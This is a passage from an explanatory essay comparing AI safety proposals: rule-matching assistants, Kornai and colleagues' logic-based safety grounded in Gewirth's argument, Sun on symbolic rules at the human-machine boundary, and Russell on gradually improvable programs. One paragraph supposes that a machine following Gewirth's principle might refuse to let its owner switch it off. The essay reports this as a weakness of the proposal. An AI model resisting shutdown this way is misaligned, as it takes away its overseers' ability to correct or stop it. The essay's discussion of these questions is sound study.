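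The system still has to decide whether a particular reply counts as assessing the risk. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that matching actions to such descriptions is difficult, and if a neural network does the matching, it could make mistakes that nobody can trace to a rule. They cite two proof-of-concept versions, one with reinforcement learning and one with a language model, but leave a proper evaluation to future work, so there is no figure yet for how much safer the assistant would be.

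In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) doubt that human values agree enough to serve as a target, so they would base safety on logic. They rely on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that any rational agent with purposes must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own, or contradict itself. Two other researchers have formalised this argument and checked it with a theorem prover. If it is correct, a machine that became more rational would also have better grounds for behaving well, so such progress would make people safer.

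Kornai and colleagues propose letting AI systems practise in a closed environment where they can only prove theorems, to find out how to combine such logic with neural networks. They say that much of this is still a research plan. A theorem prover can confirm that Gewirth's conclusion follows from his premises, but not that the premises are true. A machine might also accept the conclusion but not act on it, like the person they describe who thinks "I know I shouldn't, but" on seeing cheesecake.

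Even if the plan worked, the machine might be beneficial without being human-compatible. Gewirth's principle also protects the machine's freedom, and Kornai and colleagues reject subordinating intelligent machines to people, which they compare to slavery. Such a machine might respect everyone's rights and still refuse to let its owner switch it off.

Sun (2026) argues in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* that symbols will become less important inside AI systems and more important at the boundary between machines and people. For example, self-driving cars that exchanged enough information could cross a junction without traffic lights, but the lights would still be useful to pedestrians, who can't inspect what hundreds of cars are computing. On this view, written rules and specifications don't have to resemble what happens inside a network.

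This fits the drone, whose specification is readable and whose network is not. But a red light protects the pedestrian only if the cars stop. The verifier and the backup brakes make the drone obey its rule, while a chatbot has no comparable mechanism to make it follow its written principles. Sun's argument therefore explains why people need readable rules, but not how to make a network follow them.

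### Would readable programs solve the problem?

In an interview for ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, Stuart Russell asked why researchers train circuits instead of programs. He pointed out that people did some calculations by wiring circuits together before the Second World War, but switched to writing programs once they had general-purpose computers. A neural network is essentially a circuit, so training one looks like a step backwards.

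Russell's explanation is that a small change to a program usually stops it from working, so a computer can't easily improve it a little at a time. Statistical learning requires small changes to make a system only slightly better or worse, as changes to a network's weights usually do. He would like researchers to look for programming languages in which code could be improved gradually.

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that learned systems translate, draw and converse better than anything people know how to program. But the most successful method of one period may not be the best in the long run. In the mid-1980s, most of the excitement was about expert systems, which worked from written rules. Russell notes that today's language models exist because some researchers kept working on neural networks anyway.

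If somebody invented such a language and used it to train a program as capable as today's best chatbots, engineers could trace a bad answer to the lines that produced it, correct them and see what else the correction affected. This would be much better than fine-tuning, where training a model on insecure code can change its advice about marriage. Even if the program were too long for anyone to read in full, people could still search it and prove things about its parts.

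They would still have to decide what the program ought to do. Anyone can read the scorecard's rule that counts high income against a borrower, but reading it doesn't settle whether a fair lender would use it. But people can state the drone's aim in one sentence, and a short proof lets them use a network that nobody understands.

The main difficulty is therefore stating human aims, and sub-symbolic methods make this harder to deal with. When people can't state an aim fully, they have to rely on what a machine has learned about it, and they can't easily check what a neural network has learned. Going back to handwritten rules would remove this problem but discard what language models have learned about words like "harm", which is far more than anyone has managed to write down as rules.
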